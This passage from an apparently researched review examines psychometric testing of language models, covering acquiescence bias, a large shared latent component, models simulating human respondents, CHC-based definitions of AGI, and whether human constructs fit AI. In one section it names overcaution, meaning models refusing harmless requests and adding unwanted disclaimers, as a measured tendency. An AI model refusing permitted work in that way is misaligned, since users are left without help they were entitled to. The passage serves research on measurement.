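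$$\text{forward items: } \theta + b, \qquad \text{reverse-keyed items: } 2m - \theta + b$$

The trait pushes the two averages in opposite directions, and the bias pushes them in the same direction. If trait and bias are unrelated and there are enough items for random error to average out, the correlation between the two averages across test-takers is:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2}$$

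Bias therefore accounts for $(1+\rho)/2$ of the variance. For neuroticism, the correlation $\rho$ was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among 56 models, so bias accounted for 9% of the variance in people and 84% in models. Across all five traits, the share ranged from 9 to 16% in people and from 81 to 90% in models.

Some models were biased towards the low end of the scale rather than towards agreement. The ten proprietary models had a weaker bias than the open ones, but their average bias was still more than twice that of a typical person.

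Response bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks covering personality and attitudes to risk. The average correlation between the models' answers to different items was 0.61 where all or nearly all items were keyed in the same direction, and near zero where half were reverse-keyed.

### A large component that is not a human trait

A single dimension can also dominate scores on questionnaires about very different things. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, values and well-being. They reduced each questionnaire to one score and found that the first principal component accounted for 47.1% of the variation between models and the second for 12.0%.

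Models with high scores on the first component were more likely to claim inner experiences, such as emotions and bodily sensations, and less likely to give socially desirable answers. Three psychology interns rated 289 items on six properties, including how much each item concerned inner life and how desirable it was to agree. Together, the ratings explained 22.1% of the variation in how items correlated with the component, so this interpretation is only partial.

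Agreement bias alone probably can't explain the component, because some items correlated with it positively and others negatively. The component's size also depends on the method, since keeping only one score per questionnaire discards whatever else the answers measure. Still, 47.1% is close to the share Epoch AI found for the first component of benchmark scores. A component of that size can evidently arise without any general ability producing it.

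### A questionnaire built for language models

These failures might mean that human traits are the wrong ones to look for. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* therefore used 300 new items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers yielded five factors, which were nearly identical in the two halves of the data.

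The study then compared the models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour. It collected 2,500 answers to ordinary requests. Three language models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

| Factor | Self-description and human ratings | Human ratings and ratings by language models |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
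| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The self-descriptions correlated with human ratings at only 0.09 on average. Measurement error can't easily explain this, because the people and the rating models agreed much better with each other. The mismatch is clearest for guardedness. Raters could see which models were cautious, but those weren't the models that described themselves as cautious. With 25 models, the correlation for any one factor is imprecise, and even the 0.40 for verbosity could be due to chance.

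### Models answering as particular people

When models answer as particular people, their answers do show the correlations found in humans. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave models the Big Five answers of 816 Chinese participants and asked them to predict each person's answers to nine other questionnaires. The correlations in the predictions followed the human ones closely but were stronger. For Gemini 2.5, the slope relating predicted correlations to human ones was 1.42, so a human correlation of 0.30 corresponded to about 0.43 in the predictions.

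*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) found the same exaggeration using 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires. Each of 14 model variants received a student's answers to one questionnaire and predicted the other six. The slopes ranged from 0.52 in the smallest model to 1.53 in the largest.

Liu and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to noise filtering. People answer carelessly or misread items, which weakens the correlations between questionnaires, while a model answers more consistently. But when Hsu and colleagues corrected the human correlations for measurement error, the slopes for models with at least 7 billion parameters were still between 1.19 and 1.39.

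Exaggeration would also follow from ordinary statistics, even without a language model. Suppose we use linear regression to predict people's loneliness from a personality questionnaire. The predictions leave out everything about loneliness that the questionnaire doesn't capture, such as having just moved to a new city. If a trait correlates with actual loneliness at $r$, its correlation with predicted loneliness is:

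$$r_{\text{predicted}} = \frac{r}{R}$$

Here $R$ is the correlation between predicted and actual loneliness. If $R$ is 0.7, a human correlation of 0.35 becomes 0.50, a slope of 1.43. Correcting for measurement error removes only part of this effect, because even perfectly measured loneliness depends on more than personality. Random errors in the predictions would make them less accurate and also reduce the exaggeration. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the models that exaggerated most also predicted people's answers best.

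The exaggeration can make distinct attributes look the same. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models details such as age, education and job role and asked them to answer as Lithuanian employees. Psychologists often doubt that two scales measure different things if the estimated correlation between the underlying attributes is 0.85 or higher. In the simulated answers, an average of 67% of related scale pairs reached this threshold, compared with 33% in the real answers.

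Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also scored how closely simulated answers resembled the real data overall. The best model scored 0.81. A statistical formula fitted to other employees' answers, without a language model, scored 0.82, and the real answers of the employees being simulated scored 0.89. Models can therefore reproduce the direction of human correlations, but this requires only rough knowledge of how people's answers are related.

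### Knowing a human correlation and having one

Correlations between traits across the people a language model imitates show what the model has learned about people, and are not evidence about the model's own traits. Similarly, a novelist who knows that anxious people are often lonely may write many characters who are both, whether or not the novelist is anxious or lonely.

Looking inside the model doesn't remove this difficulty. For each of 16 scales, Hsu and colleagues measured how a model's internal activity changed when the answers in its prompt went from low to high. In the version of Qwen 2.5 14B trained to follow instructions, the similarities between these changes matched the human correlations fairly well (0.66). In the base version the match was weak (0.13), yet its answers still exaggerated the human correlations, with a slope of 1.28. The experiments don't establish that either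 version uses this internal pattern to answer, and even if one did, the pattern would be knowledge about people.

The same applies to abilities. If a model role-played 500 people with different memory spans, its reasoning scores might correlate with memory span at 0.48, as they do in people, even if the two abilities were unrelated across models.

Models are worse at imitating people's mistakes than their opinions. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) gave models detailed information about real people and had them answer as those people. In one task, the best strategy was always to choose the more probable outcome, which every model did, compared with only 30% of the people. Another task tested whether an irrelevant number would bias guesses about how many African countries there are, but three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, at least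 93% of the time. The models reproduced only 5 to 11 of the 16 biases tested. A model can do better if the prompt specifies exactly what the person can't do, as in the fractions experiment with imaginary pupils.

### What carries over to ability tests

Ability tests avoid some of these problems because they have right answers. A model can describe itself as cautious without being cautious, but it has to solve a new equation to get credit for it on an algebra test. Models also differ far more in their benchmark scores than in their Big Five scores, which gives factor analysis more variation to analyze. The failure to find human personality factors in models is therefore weak evidence about whether human ability factors would appear.

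Response bias can still affect ability tests when models choose between labelled options. Some of Meyer and colleagues' tasks asked models to choose between a risky and a safe lottery. A risk-seeking model should pick the risky lottery whether it is labelled A or B, but many models tended to pick a particular label or position. A similar bias may explain why some models in Luo and colleagues' data got every question right when the correct answer was "yes" and every question wrong when it was "no".

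The method for separating trait from bias also works for ability tests, with the signs reversed. Suppose a habit of answering "yes" raises a model's accuracy by $b$ when the correct answer is "yes" and lowers it by $b$ when the correct answer is "no". If the model's accuracy without the habit would be $A$, the two accuracies are $A + b$ and $A - b$. Their average is $A$, and half their difference is $b$. For a model that scores 90% on "yes" questions and 50% on "no" questions, $A$ is 70% and $b$ is 20 percentage points.

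Across models, accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" will correlate positively with accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "no" if ability varies more than bias toward one answer, and negatively if bias varies more. If ability and bias are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 10 and 5 points, the correlation will be (100 − 25)/(100 + 25), or 0.6. Researchers could check this correlation on any yes-or-no benchmark before looking for factors. Including equal numbers of the two kinds of question would also keep the bias out of the total score.

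Balancing the answers wouldn't solve every format problem. In the study of 25 models, the models' rankings on direct statements were unrelated to their rankings on short scenarios about the same tendencies, with an average correlation of −0.07. This is another reason to test each ability in more than one format, even when a test has high internal consistency. The questionnaire built for models had a consistency of at least 0.93 on every factor, but its scores barely predicted how the models behaved.

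## Arguments for reusing, adapting or abandoning human constructs

When a human test gives puzzling results for language models, researchers can keep the human construct and write a better test of it, revise the construct to fit the models, or abandon it and look for new ones. The choice also affects users, who form expectations of a system from words like "reasoning" and "memory" before they use it.

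### Scoring models on human abilities

Reusing human constructs is the oldest approach. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 1964 program that solved parts of intelligence tests. *AI Evaluation* (2014) proposed treating tasks as measuring instruments and abilities as the constructs they measure, with CHC theory as an example. *M3GIA* (2024) used five CHC abilities to design a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text.

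The most ambitious attempt to reuse human constructs is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory to specify the abilities this requires. McGrew, a leading CHC theorist, is a co-author. The definition lists ten abilities worth 10 points each, and divides them into narrower tasks that anyone can grade by hand.

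| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 earned 36 of the 40 points (90%) for the first four abilities but 21 of the 60 (35%) for the other six, so its total depends heavily on the weights. If the first four abilities counted for 70% instead of 40%, GPT-5 would score about 74. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable and that a total can mislead. A system with 90 points but none for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores.

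Every model scored zero on storing memories, an ability tested with tasks such as recalling what a user said the day before. This result shows the main advantage of starting from a human theory. A factor analysis of these models' scores could not have revealed the ability, because a score that is zero for every model can't correlate with anything. The researchers tested for it because CHC theory includes it.

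Human constructs can also expose what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions", in which a model uses one ability to make up for another it lacks. For example, developers can put weeks of correspondence into a model's prompt because it can't store new memories, or give it a search engine because its recall is unreliable. A benchmark that checks only the final answer would not distinguish a model that has the ability from one that compensates for lacking it.

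One objection is that this approach borrows the list of abilities from CHC theory but not the relations between them. Scores for two models can't show whether working memory and reasoning are correlated. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that a list is enough for comparing models with an educated adult, which is all they want to do. Similarly, a school can require both French and arithmetic without claiming that pupils good at one are good at the other.

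The labels can still lead people to assume that abilities are related in models as they are in humans. Freiesleben cites *A Definition of AGI* as one of two sources for the idea that a model can be extremely good at reasoning and very bad at working memory. GPT-5's scores, 7 for reasoning and 4 for working memory, are less extreme than that. It also got full marks for working memory in text and lost its points on sounds, images and video, so the 4 is of little use to someone who uses GPT-5 only for text.

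Speed is harder to reuse as a construct. People who are quick at simple tasks tend to do better on other tests. Smaller language models usually answer faster than larger ones, as Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, but that doesn't make them more intelligent. Among models, speed could easily correlate negatively with the other nine abilities. A model that became slower but much better at reasoning would then lose points on speed, even though most users would welcome the change.

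*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares several definitions of AGI and rates this one highly for its test construction and precise comparison group. But it criticizes the definition for leaving unclear whether a model passes if it can do a task only when someone prompts it to.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a version that relies less on any one theory. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, they list ten faculties from psychology and neuroscience, including attention, learning and metacognition. They leave speed off the list because it also depends on hardware and network connections, but they would still measure it. People and AI systems would take the same new tests with the same instructions and tools. Each system would get a profile showing the percentage of adults with at least a secondary education that it outperforms on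 each faculty.

They concede that some human faculties may not matter for AI, and that AI systems may have processes that people lack. But they also make the falsifiable prediction that a system seriously weak in any of the ten faculties will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

The two lists classify some abilities differently. Hendrycks and colleagues treat theory of mind as part of reasoning, worth 2 points out of 100, while the DeepMind researchers make social cognition a separate faculty. A developer who reuses human constructs therefore still has to choose between human theories.

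### Keeping the meaning that readers expect

Freiesleben gives a different reason to start from CHC theory. Readers will interpret "reasoning" in its human sense anyway, so benchmark designers should adopt that sense and check whether it fits language models. Freiesleben proposes four steps.

1. Describe the construct before writing any tests. For reasoning, this means listing the narrow tasks that belong to it, such as continuing a sequence or solving a syllogism, and stating how it should relate to other abilities.
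2. Write a benchmark for each task. The questions should represent the task well and be absent from the training data. Two independent benchmarks of the same task should agree, and their scores should predict practical results, such as how well a model fills in tax forms.
3. Combine the task scores into a weighted average for each ability, then check across many models whether the abilities correlate as expected.
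4. If they don't, revise either the benchmarks or the expected relations, and repeat.

One objection to using Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory for language models is that it is a theory of people. Freiesleben agrees, and expects that the relations between abilities may be different in models. But a theory with decades of evidence behind it is a better place to start than whatever questions happen to be available.

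Critics could also object that the word "reasoning" in a benchmark's title influences how readers interpret the scores long before anyone reaches step 3. Freiesleben's procedure addresses this by allowing the name only after the correlations come out as expected. Few current benchmarks would qualify. A developer who followed the procedure would have to publish scores under descriptive titles, such as "sequence continuation", for some time.

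### The case for abandoning human tests

In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Sühr and colleagues compare giving human tests to AI with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot's arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot is dead. They argue that human tests can go wrong in two ways. The first is population mismatch: psychologists chose and scaled the questions using answers from a particular group of people, and the relations they found need not hold outside that group. The second is construct mismatch: the attribute itself may not apply, because psychologists defined it by observing creatures with bodies and social lives.

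Their example of population mismatch is a questionnaire item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, which should measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on that trait. Sühr and colleagues then gave the questionnaire to one version of GPT-4 100 times and found a loading of 0.25. If the item and the trait both have a standard deviation of 1, the share of the item's variance that the trait explains is the square of the loading:

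$$\text{people: } 0.60^2 = 0.36 \qquad\qquad \text{GPT-4: } 0.25^2 \approx 0.06$$

Open-mindedness therefore explains 36% of the variation in people's answers but only about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's. In GPT-4, the item was almost as closely related to neuroticism, with a loading of 0.24, as to open-mindedness. All five traits together explain 42% of the variation in people's answers but only 18% in GPT-4's, based on the sum of the squared loadings.

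The example explains the problem well but is weak evidence for it. All 100 sets of answers came from repeated runs of one model, so they differ only by chance. Sühr and colleagues also had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer to each of them every time, and they accept that treating one model as a population is disputable. The study of 244 separate models, in which four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, supports their view of personality tests much better.

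Even with better evidence, population mismatch is a reason to check a test rather than to abandon what it measures. Ye and colleagues compare this mismatch to a problem in cross-cultural psychology called the "imposed etic", in which researchers use a test from one culture in another without checking that the concept means the same there. Psychologists responded by testing for equivalence and rewriting bad questions, and they kept many of the constructs.

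Construct mismatch is a stronger argument, but its strength varies by construct. Anxiety in people involves a body that reacts to threats, so it is hard to say what would count as anxiety in a language model. Arithmetic seems to require much less, since a model that reliably solves new sums can do arithmetic, whatever else is true of it. Fluid reasoning is probably closer to arithmetic than to anxiety, because psychologists define it largely by the problems a person can solve.

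*Position* also warns of practical harm. Companies advertised their models' results on the American bar exam, and a US judge later sanctioned three lawyers for citing court cases that an AI system had invented. Sühr and colleagues give no evidence that these lawyers relied on exam results, but the case illustrates the risk of doing so. The exam doesn't test whether candidates know not to make up cases, because we can usually assume that a person who passes knows this.

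The paper proposes abandoning less than its title suggests. It would keep factor analysis, checks for measurement invariance and networks of related constructs, and use them to build tests for attributes on which AI systems actually differ. It would also readmit a human construct given substantial evidence that it applied.

New tests would have many of the same problems as existing ones. *Position* notes that even comparisons between models can be unfair, because developers train them on different material. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If extra training raises a model's accuracy in law by 10 points, its overall score rises by about 1.3 points, while the same gain in chemistry adds only 0.2. Neither gain necessarily reflects a general ability. A test of a newly discovered AI attribute would have the same problem once developers began training for it. Its designers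 would also need a representative sample of models, which Sühr and colleagues list among the unsolved problems.

### Letting data from models revise the constructs

Wang and colleagues take a middle position. They would use psychologists' methods to find whatever constructs explain the behaviour of AI systems, whether or not these resemble human ones. Researchers can start with a theory or look for factors in data, as psychologists did when they derived the Big Five personality traits from words that describe people.

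Researchers who start from a human theory may have to change its definitions. In people, emotional intelligence includes awareness of one's own emotions. For AI systems, Wang and colleagues suggest dropping this part and keeping the ability to recognise, understand and respond to other people's emotions. The importance of a construct can also change. Confabulation, or producing false memories without meaning to deceive, mainly affects people with certain neurological conditions. Language models do something similar so often that a test of it could be very useful.

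Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, calls such a revised construct a "computational analog". The analog has the same role in a theory as the human construct, but the same mechanism need not produce it. For example, an analog of introspection would be a model's ability to monitor its own internal activity and report on it accurately. Having this ability wouldn't imply that the model is self-aware.

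Wang and colleagues think that good constructs would let researchers predict how a system handles tasks that nobody has tested. If a system is good at communication, clinical reasoning and problem solving, they would confidently expect it to succeed as a general medical assistant, even in kinds of practice that don't exist yet. This is too optimistic, because a hospital that knew the system had those abilities still wouldn't know whether it can use the hospital's records software, or whether it stops and asks when two records conflict. Burnell and colleagues, who are equally committed to measuring broad abilities, say that such measurements can't replace tests in the setting where people will use the system.

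A more basic objection is that the revised constructs differ from study to study. Ye and colleagues report that studies of models' values have found different sets of factors, as have studies of models' abilities. Human constructs also took a long time to settle. Psychologists first treated self-esteem as a single dimension, for example, and only later separated a person's lasting sense of worth from how they feel in a particular situation. But the population they studied stayed much the same while they worked, whereas a factor found in today's language models may not appear in the models of two years from now.

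Lin also worries that a computational analog might merely rename a pattern in a model's text. If a researcher defines model "anxiety" as hesitant wording and negative language, for example, the finding that anxious models write hesitantly is true by definition. To avoid this circularity, the researcher would have to show that the measure predicts something outside its definition, such as whether the model gives up early on a difficult task.

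### Factors without everyday names

If researchers choose constructs from data alone, some constructs will have no everyday name. Suppose a factor has high loadings on reading tables, checking contracts and translating recipes, and low loadings on all other tasks. Researchers could still call it Factor 3 and use it to predict scores on those three tasks.

Researchers who numbered a factor without saying what it measured would find it harder to extend it to new tasks, because the loadings describe only the tests already in the analysis. If they knew that it measured attention to detail, they could guess that proofreading would also depend on it and write a test to check. It would also be hard to tell whether another team's Factor 2, found with different tests, was the same factor. A manager choosing a system for an accounts department would not know whether Factor 3 was relevant.

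An unfamiliar name can prevent false inferences. Readers won't assume that a model with a high score on "Factor 3" is also good at planning. They may still give the factor a familiar meaning, however. Spearman called his general factor *g* because "intelligence" had too many meanings, but many people now treat *g* as another word for intelligence.

A compromise is to make a narrower claim in ordinary words. "Recall of paired items in a prompt" is clumsy, but users can see from it what the test measured, and it avoids the expectations that come with "working memory".

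### What to revise when a prediction fails

In the earlier example, a reasoning test and a memory test have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, so their scores should correlate at about 0.40 if the two abilities are as closely related in language models as in people (0.72). Suppose researchers test a large sample of unrelated models and find a correlation of only 0.10.

Either the tests or the expected relation could be wrong. Freiesleben calls this a version of the Duhem–Quine problem, after two philosophers who argued that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone.

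A second test of each ability would help. If the new tests have the same loadings as the old ones, the two reasoning tests should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the two memory tests at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If they do, the tests are working as intended, and the correlation between the abilities is about:

$$\frac{0.10}{0.8 \times 0.7} \approx 0.18$$

That would be good evidence that the human relation between reasoning and memory doesn't hold in these models. But if the two reasoning tests correlate at only 0.15, they aren't measuring a common ability, and the researchers have learned nothing about how reasoning relates to memory.

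A defender of reuse could still say that the two reasoning tests agree only because they share a fault, such as the same answer format. Researchers can respond by using different formats, but the defender can then suggest another fault. Freiesleben, who would suspect the benchmarks first, doesn't say when to stop suspecting them. Without a limit, researchers could replace their tests until they got the expected correlation, and no result would count against the human theory.

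One remedy is for researchers to agree in advance on the tests, the sample of models, and the correlation below which they would accept that the relation fails. They could also ask supporters and critics of reuse to approve the tests before anyone sees the scores.

If the theory fails to hold for models, that wouldn't refute it for people, because it rests on human data. The failure could refute a broader claim, such as that any system needs a good working memory to reason well. Psychologists rarely make that claim explicitly, but anyone who infers a model's memory from its reasoning score assumes something like it.

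The predictions also need to be risky. Paul Meehl, Cronbach's co-author, later wrote that good theories should face "grave danger" from the tests researchers choose. *Position* uses this standard to criticise an imaginary benchmark, IntelliBench, whose designers say it measures intelligence because models that do well on other benchmarks also do well on it. The same correlation would appear if all the benchmarks mainly reflected model size and amount of training.

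Freiesleben's example has the same weakness, because it predicts only that reasoning and working memory will correlate positively. Almost any two benchmarks correlate positively across a varied set of models, so the prediction would still hold if the memory test were replaced with a spelling test.

A researcher could make a riskier prediction by using human data to rank four abilities, including working memory, by how strongly they will correlate with reasoning in models. There are 24 possible orders, so a random guess has about a 4% chance of being right. If the order in models matched the order in people, a general tendency for big models to do well at everything would not easily explain the match.

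### Whether emotional intelligence is independent of reasoning

Freiesleben's example includes one risky prediction, that emotional intelligence and reasoning should be independent. We should ask whether this is true of people before testing it in models.

Emotional intelligence overlaps with other cognitive abilities in humans, at least when psychologists measure it as an ability, with questions that have better and worse answers. According to *TIE*, which introduces one such test, earlier studies found correlations of 0.31 to 0.39 with verbal intelligence and smaller but statistically significant correlations with fluid reasoning. MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014) gave 688 students tests of emotional intelligence and of five CHC abilities. In *Emotional intelligence is a second-stratum factor of intelligence*, they suggested adding emotional intelligence to the CHC hierarchy at the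 same level as fluid reasoning.

Freiesleben supports the expected independence with a 2008 article by the psychologists John Mayer, Peter Salovey and David Caruso. The same three have since endorsed the opposite position in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025), which describes emotional intelligence as one of the broad abilities in CHC theory. Those abilities correlate positively, so a researcher who starts from CHC theory should expect a positive correlation here too.

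Some evidence does favour Freiesleben. Völker (2020), in *An Examination of Ability Emotional Intelligence*, tested 188 students and found that recognising, understanding and managing emotions were related mainly to acquired knowledge. Regulating one's own emotions had the weakest relation to the other abilities. *How multidimensional is emotional intelligence* also found that self-regulation was independent of general ability. In *The Role of Intelligence Quotient and Emotional Intelligence in Cognitive Control Processes*, emotional intelligence correlated with vocabulary but not with performance on matrix puzzles. So emotional intelligence is only weakly linked to fluid reasoning, and self-regulation may not be linked to it at all.

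The tests may also be flawed. *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?* (Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues, 2014) examined an earlier version of the most widely used test and found that, on most questions, the people most likely to choose the best answer were not those with the most emotional intelligence. Such a test will underestimate correlations. If its reliability were 0.5 and the reasoning test's were 0.8, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as about 0.25.

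This would matter in practice at Freiesleben's third step. Suppose that emotional intelligence and reasoning correlated at 0.3 across models, roughly as emotional and verbal ability do in people. Researchers who expected zero would conclude that something was wrong and might rewrite two sound benchmarks. If the correlation were zero, they would count it as a success, even though it would differ from the human pattern.

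The mistake is easy to correct, because Freiesleben uses the example only to illustrate the procedure. Researchers could instead predict that reasoning will correlate less with emotional intelligence than with working memory. But the example shows that the human theory can change while researchers are applying it to models, so they need to check the current human evidence for each relation.

### When a revised construct is still the same one

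If a construct gets its meaning from its relations, changing the relations changes the construct. Freiesleben accepts this and says that researchers who place reasoning in different networks of relations have different conceptions of it. Taken strictly, this view has the odd consequence that nobody could discover that reasoning is unrelated to working memory in language models, because anything unrelated to working memory wouldn't be reasoning.

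We can treat some of a construct's relations as more central than others. Fluid reasoning has to involve solving new problems, so a model that can't solve any doesn't have it. Psychologists discovered its correlation with working memory later, by testing people. If that correlation were absent in language models, we could still say that they reason, just as psychologists could call children's puzzle-solving "reasoning" before anyone had measured the children's memory.

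We use the word "memory" for computers even though most of the relations between memory and other abilities in people don't hold for them. A computer's memory stores information and lets a program retrieve it, which was enough to justify the name. Nobody now expects a laptop with more memory to be wiser or better at recognising faces. Expectations carried over from human memory did no lasting harm, because people had years to learn how computers behaved and because computers didn't talk like someone who remembers. Language models do talk that way, so their users may take longer to drop those expectations.

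The revised version of emotional intelligence is harder to judge. Wang and colleagues remove awareness of one's own emotions, which many people would consider essential. But the parts they keep include recognising and understanding emotions, which Völker found were more closely related to other abilities than regulating one's own emotions was. The revised construct might therefore behave more like an ordinary ability than the original does.

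If researchers revise all of a construct's relations, including which tasks count as examples of it, only the name is left, and keeping it would be misleading. There is no exact point at which this happens, but researchers can check by asking what a reader would infer from the name and how many of those inferences are still true. If a model's "reasoning" score predicts how it handles new problems but not how well it remembers or plans, the name needs a qualification next to the score rather than in an appendix.

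### Choosing by purpose

Much of the disagreement disappears once researchers say what they want the construct for. To compare models with people, they need tests that both can take, so human constructs are the natural choice. They can report that a model sorts cards more accurately than 60% of adults under the same conditions without knowing what card sorting measures. To claim that the model has better executive functions than those adults, they also need evidence of measurement invariance, meaning that the test measures the same construct in the same way in models and people.

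Researchers don't need human constructs to predict how models will perform. They can use any combination of scores that predicts well for models they haven't yet tested, including unnamed factors or a plain average, which has done well so far. Constructs become more useful when the new task is unlike anything in the data, because researchers can then base a prediction only on a theory about what the task requires.

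Explanation is the hardest purpose to justify. Lin argues that more ambitious claims should require stronger evidence. Using a model to classify text requires showing only that it is accurate and reliable. Claiming that a model has theory of mind requires evidence that the test measures theory of mind, and using the model to explain human thought also requires evidence about how it produces its answers. Research on models' internal components has so far mostly explained narrow behaviours such as addition, not broad ones such as reasoning.

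Human theories can still supply hypotheses about models, even if their constructs don't fit models well. If control of attention links working memory to reasoning in people, a developer could train one copy of a model to ignore irrelevant text, give another copy the same amount of unrelated training, and test both on reasoning problems without distractions. If only the first copy improved, the human theory would have led the developer to a real cause of the model's reasoning performance. If neither improved, the developer would have a reason to look for an explanation outside human psychology.
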